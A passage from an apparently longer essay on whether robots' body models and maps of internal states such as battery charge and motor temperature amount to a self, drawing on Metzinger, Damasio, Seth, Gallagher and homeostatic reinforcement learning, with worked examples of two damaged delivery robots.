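Kriegman and colleagues' robot of soft cubes, which moves in a fixed rhythm and has no model of its body, comes close to the first kind. The 2006 robot is an example of the second. Metzinger uses it in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008) to show that a system doesn't have to be alive to have a self-model, and that a self-model can be entirely unconscious. He calls this kind of control over one's body the "decisive first step towards becoming an autonomous agent", but adds that "awareness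 obviously is a second step".

For that step, the self-model would have to be part of one overall model of the world, available to attention and experienced as present now. It would also have to be transparent, meaning the system can't recognise it as a model. When people look at their hand, they experience a hand, not their brain's representation of one. The 2006 robot uses a simulated body to test movements, but it has no wider model of a world with itself at the centre.

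Metzinger applies the idea of transparency only to conscious representations. This robot's models are unconscious, so they are neither transparent nor recognised as models in his sense, even though the robot compares 15 candidate models of its body and discards the bad ones.

Metzinger suggests that sleepwalkers and people having certain epileptic seizures may also have second-order embodiment without third-order embodiment. Damasio's patient who drank coffee during a seizure would fit this description. Metzinger and Damasio could agree that the patient used a map of his limbs without any sense of self, and disagree only about whether to call that map a self-model.

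Metzinger and Damasio differ more over the body's interior. Metzinger includes the immune system and the regulatory processes in the upper brain stem and hypothalamus in the unconscious human self-model, so it contains much of what Damasio calls the protoself. But his definition of second-order embodiment doesn't require an interior, so the robot can qualify.

Cotard syndrome, a delusion in which patients may insist that they are dead, illustrates this difference. Metzinger describes these patients as "emotionally disembodied" but says they still have third-order embodiment, because they experience themselves as something that takes up space, has senses and could act. On his account, a conscious model of the body's shape and abilities would be enough for an embodied self, even if the person no longer felt alive.

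The syndrome doesn't refute Damasio, though, because these patients' brains still receive signals from the heart and gut and still regulate those organs. Metzinger himself attributes the syndrome to severe depression changing the emotional part of the self-model, which is different from losing the map of the body's interior.

Metzinger's examples also give sight a larger role than Damasio's protoself does. Philip, a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, had a phantom left arm that had felt paralysed for years. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's right arm appeared where the left one would be. When Philip moved both arms together, he felt the phantom's elbow and wrist move, but the phantom froze again when he closed his eyes.

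So seeing an arm can change how a person feels their body from within, which counts against treating the seen arm as just another object. But Philip already felt that he had a left arm, and the mirror changed what that arm seemed to be doing. His case doesn't show that pictures alone could create a felt body, and the camera-based robots have only pictures to learn their shape from.

Another of Metzinger's cases makes learning look less important. AZ, a woman born without forearms or legs, has felt phantom versions of them for as long as she can remember. She can't have learned about these limbs by moving them. The phantoms may come from an innate model of the body, or from watching other people. Either way, a model can be part of someone's felt body even if, unlike the robots, they didn't learn it from their own movements.

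### What would a minimal self need?

Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, look for the simplest conscious experience of being a self. They propose three features: identification with a body as a whole, a sense of being located somewhere, and a perspective that originates inside the represented body. They think these are sufficient together but are less certain that each is necessary.

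Part of their evidence comes from the full-body illusion. In an experiment by Lenggenhager and colleagues, participants wore a headset that showed video of their own back, so they seemed to see a body in front of them. An experimenter stroked their real back while they watched the strokes on the virtual one. When the strokes they felt and saw were synchronized, participants felt more as if the virtual body was theirs, and they judged themselves to be closer to it than they were. The effect was weaker or absent when they saw a rectangular object instead of a body.

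A robot's body model could supply some of what Blanke and Metzinger require.

Chen and colleagues' 2022 model does best on location, because it can compute whether the arm fills any given point in space and so represents the arm as occupying a definite volume. But people experience themselves as located in the present as well as in space, and the network's output does not represent a present moment.

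A perspective is harder to attribute to the 2022 arm, because all five of its cameras viewed it from outside. Putting the origin of the coordinates inside the arm's base would not by itself create a point of view. If engineers then moved the origin a metre to the left and adjusted all the other coordinates to match, the planner would choose the same movements. A camera mounted on the robot would come closer, because objects near the robot would look bigger and could hide the ones behind them. Blanke and Metzinger call this a weak first-person perspective, the purely geometrical kind that Liang said even a camera could have.

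The robot does not identify with its body. Blanke and Metzinger hold that people identify with their bodies because their models of them are conscious and transparent. A robot's software can use a model to control the arm without the model being conscious or transparent.

One of the measures in the experiment would not reveal this. Suppose a camera calibration error shifts every recorded point 20 cm to the left. The trained model would then place the whole arm 20 cm to the left, much as the participants misjudged their own position. The robot's shift would be just a calibration error, whereas the participants' shift came with a reported feeling that the virtual body was theirs.

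In Blanke and Metzinger's account, a minimal self doesn't require action. People in the illusion stood still while someone stroked their backs, and their experience of owning a body still changed. Blanke and Metzinger conclude that an artificial system could have a minimal self without any means of moving. But their participants had all spent years controlling a body, and they accept that this experience helps to produce the minimal self in practically all humans. The illusion shows that people can feel they own a body they are not controlling at that moment, but it doesn't show that someone who had never acted could feel this.

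Other researchers base the minimal self on different abilities. Nguyen and colleagues include agency, so on their account a robot that identifies its own hand by moving it has part of what a minimal self requires. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) belongs to this line of work. Cebrian (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, treats self-recognition as a foundation of the minimal self and reports that a language model connected to a mobile robot's sensors could infer that it was a robot and how it moved.

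That inference is different from identification in Blanke and Metzinger's sense. Damasio's patient Emily inferred that the face in the mirror was hers, but she didn't need an inference to feel that she was someone. A language model has also learned from a lot of text about robots, so it could work out from wheel and camera data what kind of machine it was connected to, much as an engineer could.

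### Seth and Gallagher on the body's interior

In *Being You* (2021), Seth argues that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and that the most basic experience of self comes from predicting these internal signals in ways that help keep the body alive.

Such predictions work partly as targets. On this account, when a person stands up and their blood pressure drops, it no longer matches what the brain predicts, and reflexes remove the mismatch by bringing the pressure back to the expected level. Seth thinks this explains why moods and emotions, which reflect how well the body is being regulated, don't have a shape or location the way a chair does.

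Some robots also act to remove a mismatch. Li and colleagues' controller changes the motor commands until points on the robot reach their target positions, so the procedure is not unique to living things. Seth's account depends on which quantities the system controls and why. Someone can tell the robot to stop aiming for a position without harming it, but a person always needs blood pressure to stay alive.

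The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who distinguishes body schema from body image, thinks philosophers have long ignored interoception. In *Phenomenology and interoception*, Gallagher (2024) complains that even recent work on embodiment tends to concentrate on the body schema and on what a person can do, and pays less attention to emotion and even less to the body's interior. Robots that model only their limbs also leave out the interior.

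Gallagher uses a thought experiment by the medieval philosopher Avicenna to show what this leaves out. A man comes into existence fully grown, floating in a void. He can't see, no air touches him, and his limbs don't touch each other. Avicenna says the man would still be certain that he existed, and concludes that the self is distinct from the body.

Gallagher points out that the floating man would still have interoception. People in sensory deprivation experiments often notice sensations from inside their bodies more, because there is less to distract them. Avicenna's certainty that the man would have a self might therefore depend on bodily information that Avicenna did not remove. The floating man is roughly the reverse of the 2022 arm, which has detailed information about its shape and none about its condition.

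Philosophers would disagree about whether a self would remain if all interoception could be removed as well. Gallagher cites Nicholas Humphrey's view that there is no self without sensation. On a rival view, anyone who is conscious at all is at least minimally aware of themselves, whatever they are conscious of. Gallagher himself thinks human experience depends on interoception, proprioception and exteroception working together, and he doesn't put the interior first. He would probably consider a map of the interior alone incomplete too.

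### Which disagreements are about words?

Describing the 2022 arm without the word "self" can show whether Lipson and Damasio disagree about the facts or only about the word. They could both accept that the arm predicts which points its body fills, that it uses these predictions to avoid obstacles, and that its model contains nothing about its interior. If Lipson means only this by "a primitive form of self-awareness", he and Damasio have no factual dispute about the arm.

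Joshua Bongard, who built the 2006 robot with Lipson and Zykov, told The Engineer that it could "build up a sense of self", by which he meant a description of its own body. The phrase can still mislead people, because many readers would take it to mean a feeling. The San Juan Daily Star reports that Bongard now thinks consciousness has an essentially bodily aspect, while the roboticist Antonio Chella thinks it requires language. If Chella is right, neither a better body model nor a map of the body's interior would be enough to make a robot conscious.

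A factual disagreement remains about where self-simulation leads. Lipson expects robots to develop human-like self-awareness gradually as they simulate themselves more accurately and further ahead. Metzinger would expect a robot to stay unconscious unless its body model, however accurate, also met his further conditions. For Damasio and Seth, a robot would need a different kind of improvement from better predictions about its limbs.

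Metzinger also disagrees with Damasio about what it takes to feel embodied. Metzinger thinks a brain kept alive in a vat might still feel embodied, because people can have vivid bodily experiences in dreams and when surgeons stimulate the brain directly. Gallagher recounts Damasio's 1994 reply to this kind of example. To have normal experiences, the brain would need the signals a body usually sends it, so whoever ran the vat would have to build a substitute for the body.

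If a substitute is enough, engineers might be able to build one for a robot. But in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that simulating the regulation of a body is not the same as having a body to keep alive.

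## What would a map of a robot's interior contain, and what would it add?

A map of a robot's interior would contain the quantities that determine whether the robot can keep working, mainly its battery charge and the temperatures of its motors and processor. A robot that had this map as well as a model of its body could choose movements for their effect on its own condition as well as for where they take it. It could also tell whether a change to its body had made that body worse. Engineers can already measure most of these quantities, and ordinary planning software can provide many of the benefits.

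### Which quantities have limits?

| Variable | How a robot can measure it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Voltage and current | The whole robot stops, including its computer |
| Motor temperature | Sensor in the motor, or an estimate from its current | The motor cuts out or its insulation burns, but other motors can carry on |
| Processor temperature | Sensor on the chip | The processor slows down, then switches off |
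| Fluid pressure, in limbs driven by oil or air | Pressure gauge | Too low and the limb goes slack; too high and something bursts |
| Wear | Extra play, friction or current | Usually no sharp limit, only a decline until a part breaks |
| Breach of the skin | A broken conducting path in the skin | None by itself, but a leak or water may then stop the robot |

Battery charge is a robot's closest counterpart to blood chemistry, because everything else in the robot depends on it. RAIBO2, a four-legged robot, used 1,280 of its battery's 2,016 watt-hours to run a marathon. At that rate, it would have run out of charge after about 67 km, even with undamaged legs.

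Wear is harder to quantify. Avtges and colleagues note that soft actuators, the flexible parts that move a soft robot, often last only hours or even minutes in continuous use. For the lattice cylinders in their robot wrist, they assumed that more than three cuts or burns would leave a cylinder unable to produce useful forces. Although assumed, this threshold is a limit in the required sense.

Crossing most of these limits does less lasting harm than crossing an animal's. A robot with an empty battery works again once someone charges it, even weeks later, but nobody can revive a person whose brain has gone too long without oxygen. Burnt insulation and burst chambers are closer to the animal's case because the robot can't recover from them without new parts.

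### Logging, regulating and mapping

A robot logs a variable if its software only records the reading, such as a motor temperature that a technician might look up after a breakdown. It regulates a variable if a reading leads to an action that brings the variable back into range, such as returning to the charger when the battery falls to 20%. Many robots already do this for one variable at a time.

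Separate rules can conflict. Suppose one rule sends a robot to its charger when its battery falls below 20%, and another makes it stand still when a motor passes 75 °C. At 15% charge and 78 °C, the rules require opposite actions, so an engineer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) studies this problem in a robot that fails if its charge gets too low or its temperature too high. The experiment tested a component that weighs the robot's needs and compared it with a simple threshold, which switched on when charge fell below 2.5 from a starting value of 5.0. In runs of at most 29 minutes, the robot attended to another task without running low on charge.

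A map of a robot's interior would combine several readings, so that the robot's response to one could depend on the others. On Damasio's account, the brain's maps of the body also record where a disturbance is. If a robot has only a single figure for motor heat, all it can do in response is slow down. If it has a temperature for every joint and a model of its own body, its planner can look for a gait that puts less load on a hot knee. An interior map would therefore make the body model more useful without replacing it.

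The readings could also affect what a robot learns and which objects it attends to. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a research institute's announcement, describes interoceptive AI, a framework published in August 2026 that uses internal states in this way. For example, a charging station that hardly matters to a robot with a full battery could become the most important thing in view when the battery is nearly empty. The framework's developers argue that internal states make a good reference because they stay available and relevant even when the surroundings change completely.

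### A machine with something to lose

In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that sense their own condition. The material would register a cut, a stretch or a rise in temperature where it occurred, and the robot would use these signals to keep itself intact. Rigid robots can have internal sensors too, but a soft body has many more states between working and broken, so the robot has more to sense and regulate.

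Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, summarise the proposal as two claims. Machines with something like homeostasis could have a "feeling-like device" that motivates and evaluates their behaviour, and this device might help them adapt when the world changes. They criticise most earlier "homeostatic" machines for regulating arbitrary numbers that a designer had labelled as needs. These numbers could go wrong without affecting the machine's ability to operate.

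They tested the second claim with a neural network that has no body. It classified images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate, which sets how much the network adjusts after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the program compared two copies of the network on recent images, one with the changed rate and one with the current rate. The network "ingested" the digit only if the changed rate gave better accuracy.

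Man and colleagues then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen digits, making what the network had learned out of date. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

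This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels change quickly, but it's weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. The self-regulating network settled on a different rate from the one both networks started with, so a constant rate chosen to suit the fast changes might have done as well. Man and colleagues did not test such a rate, or compare their method with standard programs that adjust the rate automatically.

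The danger to the network is also milder than they suggest. In their published outline of the algorithm, the network's own label determines whether the rate rises or falls, so a misread digit has the effect the network predicted. A poisonous berry, by contrast, harms an animal even if the animal mistakes it for an edible one.

### Rewarding a return to the set points

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers normally choose the reward, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did for their simulated robots. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives the reward from the state of the body.

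Each regulated variable h has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together, and the reward r is the reduction in drive:

D = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a robot's set points are 80% charge and a motor temperature of 40 °C, and one percentage point of charge counts as much as one degree. At 50% and 80 °C, the drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50. The robot can do one of two things:

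- If it charges to 71% while the motors stay hot, the drive falls to √(9² + 40²) = 41, for a reward of 9.
- If it rests until the motors reach 56 °C while the charge stays the same, the drive falls to √(30² + 16²) = 34, for a reward of 16.

The robot should rest first. But if its motors had already been at 40 °C, the same charging would have reduced the drive from 30 to 9, for a reward of 21. The value of charging depends on the motors' temperature, and this kind of interaction distinguishes a map from a set of independent thresholds. If the motors were cool and the battery were at 80%, charging it by another 10 points would move the robot away from its set point, for a reward of −10.

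The formula doesn't determine how many degrees a percentage point is worth. If each point counted three times as much, charging would earn about 50 and resting about 7, so the robot would charge first. An engineer has to choose this conversion rate and the set points, whereas in animals evolution has largely determined both.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that collecting the most reward is equivalent to keeping the body closest to its set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. For example, one plan might take the drive from 50 to 34 and then to 10, while another takes it from 50 to 90 and then to 10. If both steps' rewards count equally, each plan earns 40, even though the second nearly destroys the robot on the way. If the second step's reward counts for only 90% of its value, the safer plan earns 37.6 and the dangerous one 32.

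A program that learns in this way can also act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to compensate in advance. A robot could similarly cool its motors before a steep climb, which a rule that waits for 75 °C can't do.

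Simulations give some support to this way of defining reward. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) found that rewards based on the change in drive worked best of the definitions they compared. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), the same line of research found that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This makes sense, because an agent with that reward has no reason to stop eating when it's full.

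Other agents regulate more variables. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* presents one modelled on desert lizards, which balances temperature with energy, hydration, security and mating. This agent was more efficient and stable than a control agent that had no information about its own internal state. The developers of interoceptive AI also built a virtual world called EVAAA, where agents must manage satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage while avoiding predators.

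Man and colleagues' criticism of arbitrary needs applies to most of these simulations. If a virtual animal's hydration reaches zero, the episode ends because a programmer wrote that rule, and the computer running the animal is unaffected. A physical robot's charge is different because its battery also powers the program that regulates the charge.

There has been much less work on physical robots. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that the method can work in the real world. It gives no figures for how long that robot kept itself within its limits or how it compared with one that used simple thresholds, so the review doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

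### Pain reflexes, healing materials and spare parts

Some robots react to possible harm without any general map of their condition. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin developed an artificial pain reflex for a robot arm with a touch sensor. Their controller sorts harmful contact into light, moderate and severe "pain". The arm withdraws from light contact and returns when the contact ends. It withdraws faster and farther from moderate contact, and after severe contact it goes passive so that its motors don't worsen the damage.

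This reflex protects the arm, but in people pain also changes later behavior. Someone with a sprained ankle avoids putting weight on it for days, takes the lift instead of the stairs and may cancel a walk. To do something similar, the robot would need a lasting record of the damage and a planner that uses it. Damasio has compared a robot with touch and pain sensors to one that smiles when someone talks to it. In his view, such signals communicate something to people, which is different from computing an internal experience.

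Self-healing materials can close a cut as well as detect it. In *Self-healing robots that 'feel pain'*, the University of Cambridge describes its part in SHERO, a European project on soft robots made from such materials. *Machine learning to help develop self-healing robots that ‘feel pain’*, from the university's engineering department, reports €3 million in funding from the European Commission. The Cambridge team planned to use machine learning to detect damage, locate it and control the healing. Both announcements describe aims rather than results.

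A robot that did all this would come closer to homeostasis than the self-modelling robots do, because it would restore its body. If each patch of skin healed independently, the robot still wouldn't need an interior map, but it would need one to decide whether to finish a job before healing, or which of two cuts to close first.

Lipson's laboratory at Columbia has worked on robots that replace parts of their bodies. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes robots built from bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, can extend from 28 to 43 cm, and has a magnet at each end. Six bars formed a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope.

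"Metabolism" here means taking in and shedding parts. The robots do have a little internal sensing. Each link monitors its battery voltage and how far its motors have extended. When the voltage falls below a critical level, the link's program contracts it fully, which pulls the magnets back so that the link drops off. Wyder and colleagues compare this to programmed cell death. In one demonstration, a robot latched onto a fresh link, dropped the dead one and attached the replacement as its new walking stick.

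A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, so the robot did not decide that it needed a replacement. The links can't share power through their magnets, so a fresh link doesn't recharge its neighbours. The low-voltage rule regulates which links stay attached, but nothing combines the voltages into a map that guides the whole robot. Wyder and colleagues leave sensors for electric current and motion to future versions.

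### Two robots with the same broken leg

Suppose two identical four-legged robots each break the same leg 150 metres from where they must deliver a parcel. Both have since learned accurate models of their damaged bodies. Robot A has only this model, while Robot B also tracks its battery charge and the temperature of every motor. The figures below are invented, but they follow standard motor physics, in which heating rises with the square of the current.

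In normal walking, the hottest motor settles at 50 °C, which is 30 degrees above the surrounding air. It cuts out at 80 °C. Each robot has two ways to limp:

| Gait | Speed | Power | Time for 150 m | Energy for 150 m | Current in the hottest motor | Temperature it would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast limp | 0.20 m/s | 150 W | 12.5 min | 31 Wh | 2 times normal | 140 °C |
| Slow limp | 0.15 m/s | 130 W | 16.7 min | 36 Wh | 1.3 times normal | 71 °C |

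The motor takes time to heat up. If it starts at 50 °C and its heating has a time constant of 20 minutes, its temperature after t minutes of fast limping is

T = 140 − 90 e^(−t/20)

Robot A chooses the fast limp because its model correctly predicts that this gait is faster. The motor reaches 80 °C after about 8.1 minutes, when the robot has covered 97 metres, and cuts out with 53 metres to go.

Robot B's choice depends on how much charge is left:

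| Charge left | What robot B does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Wh | Takes the slow limp | Arrives after about 17 minutes |
| 33 Wh | Takes the fast limp for 8 minutes, rests for 6, then continues | Arrives after about 18.5 minutes, having used about 32 Wh |
| 25 Wh | Abandons the delivery and calls for help | Keeps enough charge to stay in contact |

With 33 watt-hours, the robot can no longer manage the slow limp, which needs 36. Resting cools the motor enough for the last 53 metres and uses only about one watt-hour if the robot draws 10 watts while standing still.

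Engineers have tested part of this comparison on a real robot with intact legs, a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg. With its ordinary walking controller, the motors overheated in about five minutes. When the engineers added a second controller that corrected the movements according to motor temperature, the robot walked for more than 13 minutes.

An ordinary cost function, a formula that scores each plan so that software can pick the best, could reproduce all three of robot B's choices without requiring a self or feelings. An engineer would program the planner to minimise delivery time while keeping every motor below 80 °C and using no more energy than the battery holds. If no plan met these conditions, the robot would call for help.

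But the planner does need up-to-date readings of heat and charge. Suppose an engineer gave robot A a fixed penalty for high motor currents and no sensors for heat or charge. Robot A would choose the slow limp however much charge it had. That is the right choice with 40 watt-hours left, but with 33 the robot would run out of charge after about 137 metres. The preference for small movements in Hu and colleagues' arm is fixed in the same way.

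Homeostatic reinforcement learning also uses a cost function. Yoshida and colleagues describe the drive as a cost function that depends only on the internal state. Supporters can claim that one formula could apply to walking, lifting and anything else the robot does, and that the robot could learn for itself which actions affect its condition. But an engineer who adds the same limits to every planner gets much of the same benefit.

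A robot rewarded only for keeping its battery charged and its motors cool would do best by staying at its charger, so robot B also needs a reason to leave and deliver the parcel. AlphaGalileo gives the example of a planetary rover that pauses its work when its battery or temperature becomes unsafe, because it has to stay operational to complete the mission. In this example, self-regulation is a means to the assigned task. For robot B, self-regulation and delivery conflict only when it has too little charge to deliver the parcel safely.

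### Model error and injury

When robot A's motor cuts out, its body model no longer predicts what the leg will do. If the robot relearns its body at that point, its new model will have a seized joint. When the motor cools, the joint works again and the new model is wrong too. Robot A has registered two changes in its body, although the body's structure hasn't changed since the leg broke. Robot B can attribute the cut-out to heat and wait for the motor to cool.

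An injury makes the body less able to function or to keep itself within its limits. Injury and prediction error often occur together, but each can occur without the other:

| Change | Body model's prediction error | The robot's condition |
|---|---|---|
| A stick extends the 2022 arm | Rises | No worse, and its reach is longer |
| Someone glues a cut lattice cylinder | Rises | Better |
| A motor reaches 78 °C while still obeying commands | Stays the same | Worse |
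| A leg breaks | Rises | Worse |
| The robot relearns its body after the break | Returns to normal | Still worse |

Avtges and colleagues, who glued cut cylinders, write that their method doesn't distinguish damage from repair. The method is useful for restoring accurate force readings after either one, but not for deciding whether the robot needs help.

The two robots differ most clearly in the last row. Suppose the intact robots could walk at 0.25 metres per second on 100 watts, which gave them a range of 360 metres on 40 watt-hours. The slow limp cuts that range to about 166 metres, and relearning the body doesn't restore the lost 194 metres. Robot A's model error has gone, but robot B's readings still show that walking uses more energy per metre and heats one motor more than before.

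A robot can't detect every injury from heat and charge. If it loses a camera, it may stay cool and use slightly less power. It would need another variable for whether its parts still work, like the damage variable in EVAAA. Somebody has to decide which changes count as damage. The stick would be a useful tool if the robot had to reach a high shelf, but a fault if it had to work inside a narrow pipe.

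### Would its condition matter to the robot?

Robot B protects its charge, but this doesn't settle whether running out would matter to it. The developers of interoceptive AI warn against treating internal regulation as evidence of consciousness, and point out that nobody concludes that existing robots experience the battery levels and mechanical strain they monitor. Man and colleagues' stronger requirement is that a machine's ability to operate should depend on what it regulates, but meeting it doesn't settle the question either. A laptop that saves its work and switches off at 5% charge is protecting the power its own program runs on, and few people think running out would matter to the laptop.

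Cooperman quotes Damasio as saying that "we can't rule out" something developing that would give a machine a sense of itself. He adds that it would not be a consciousness like ours.
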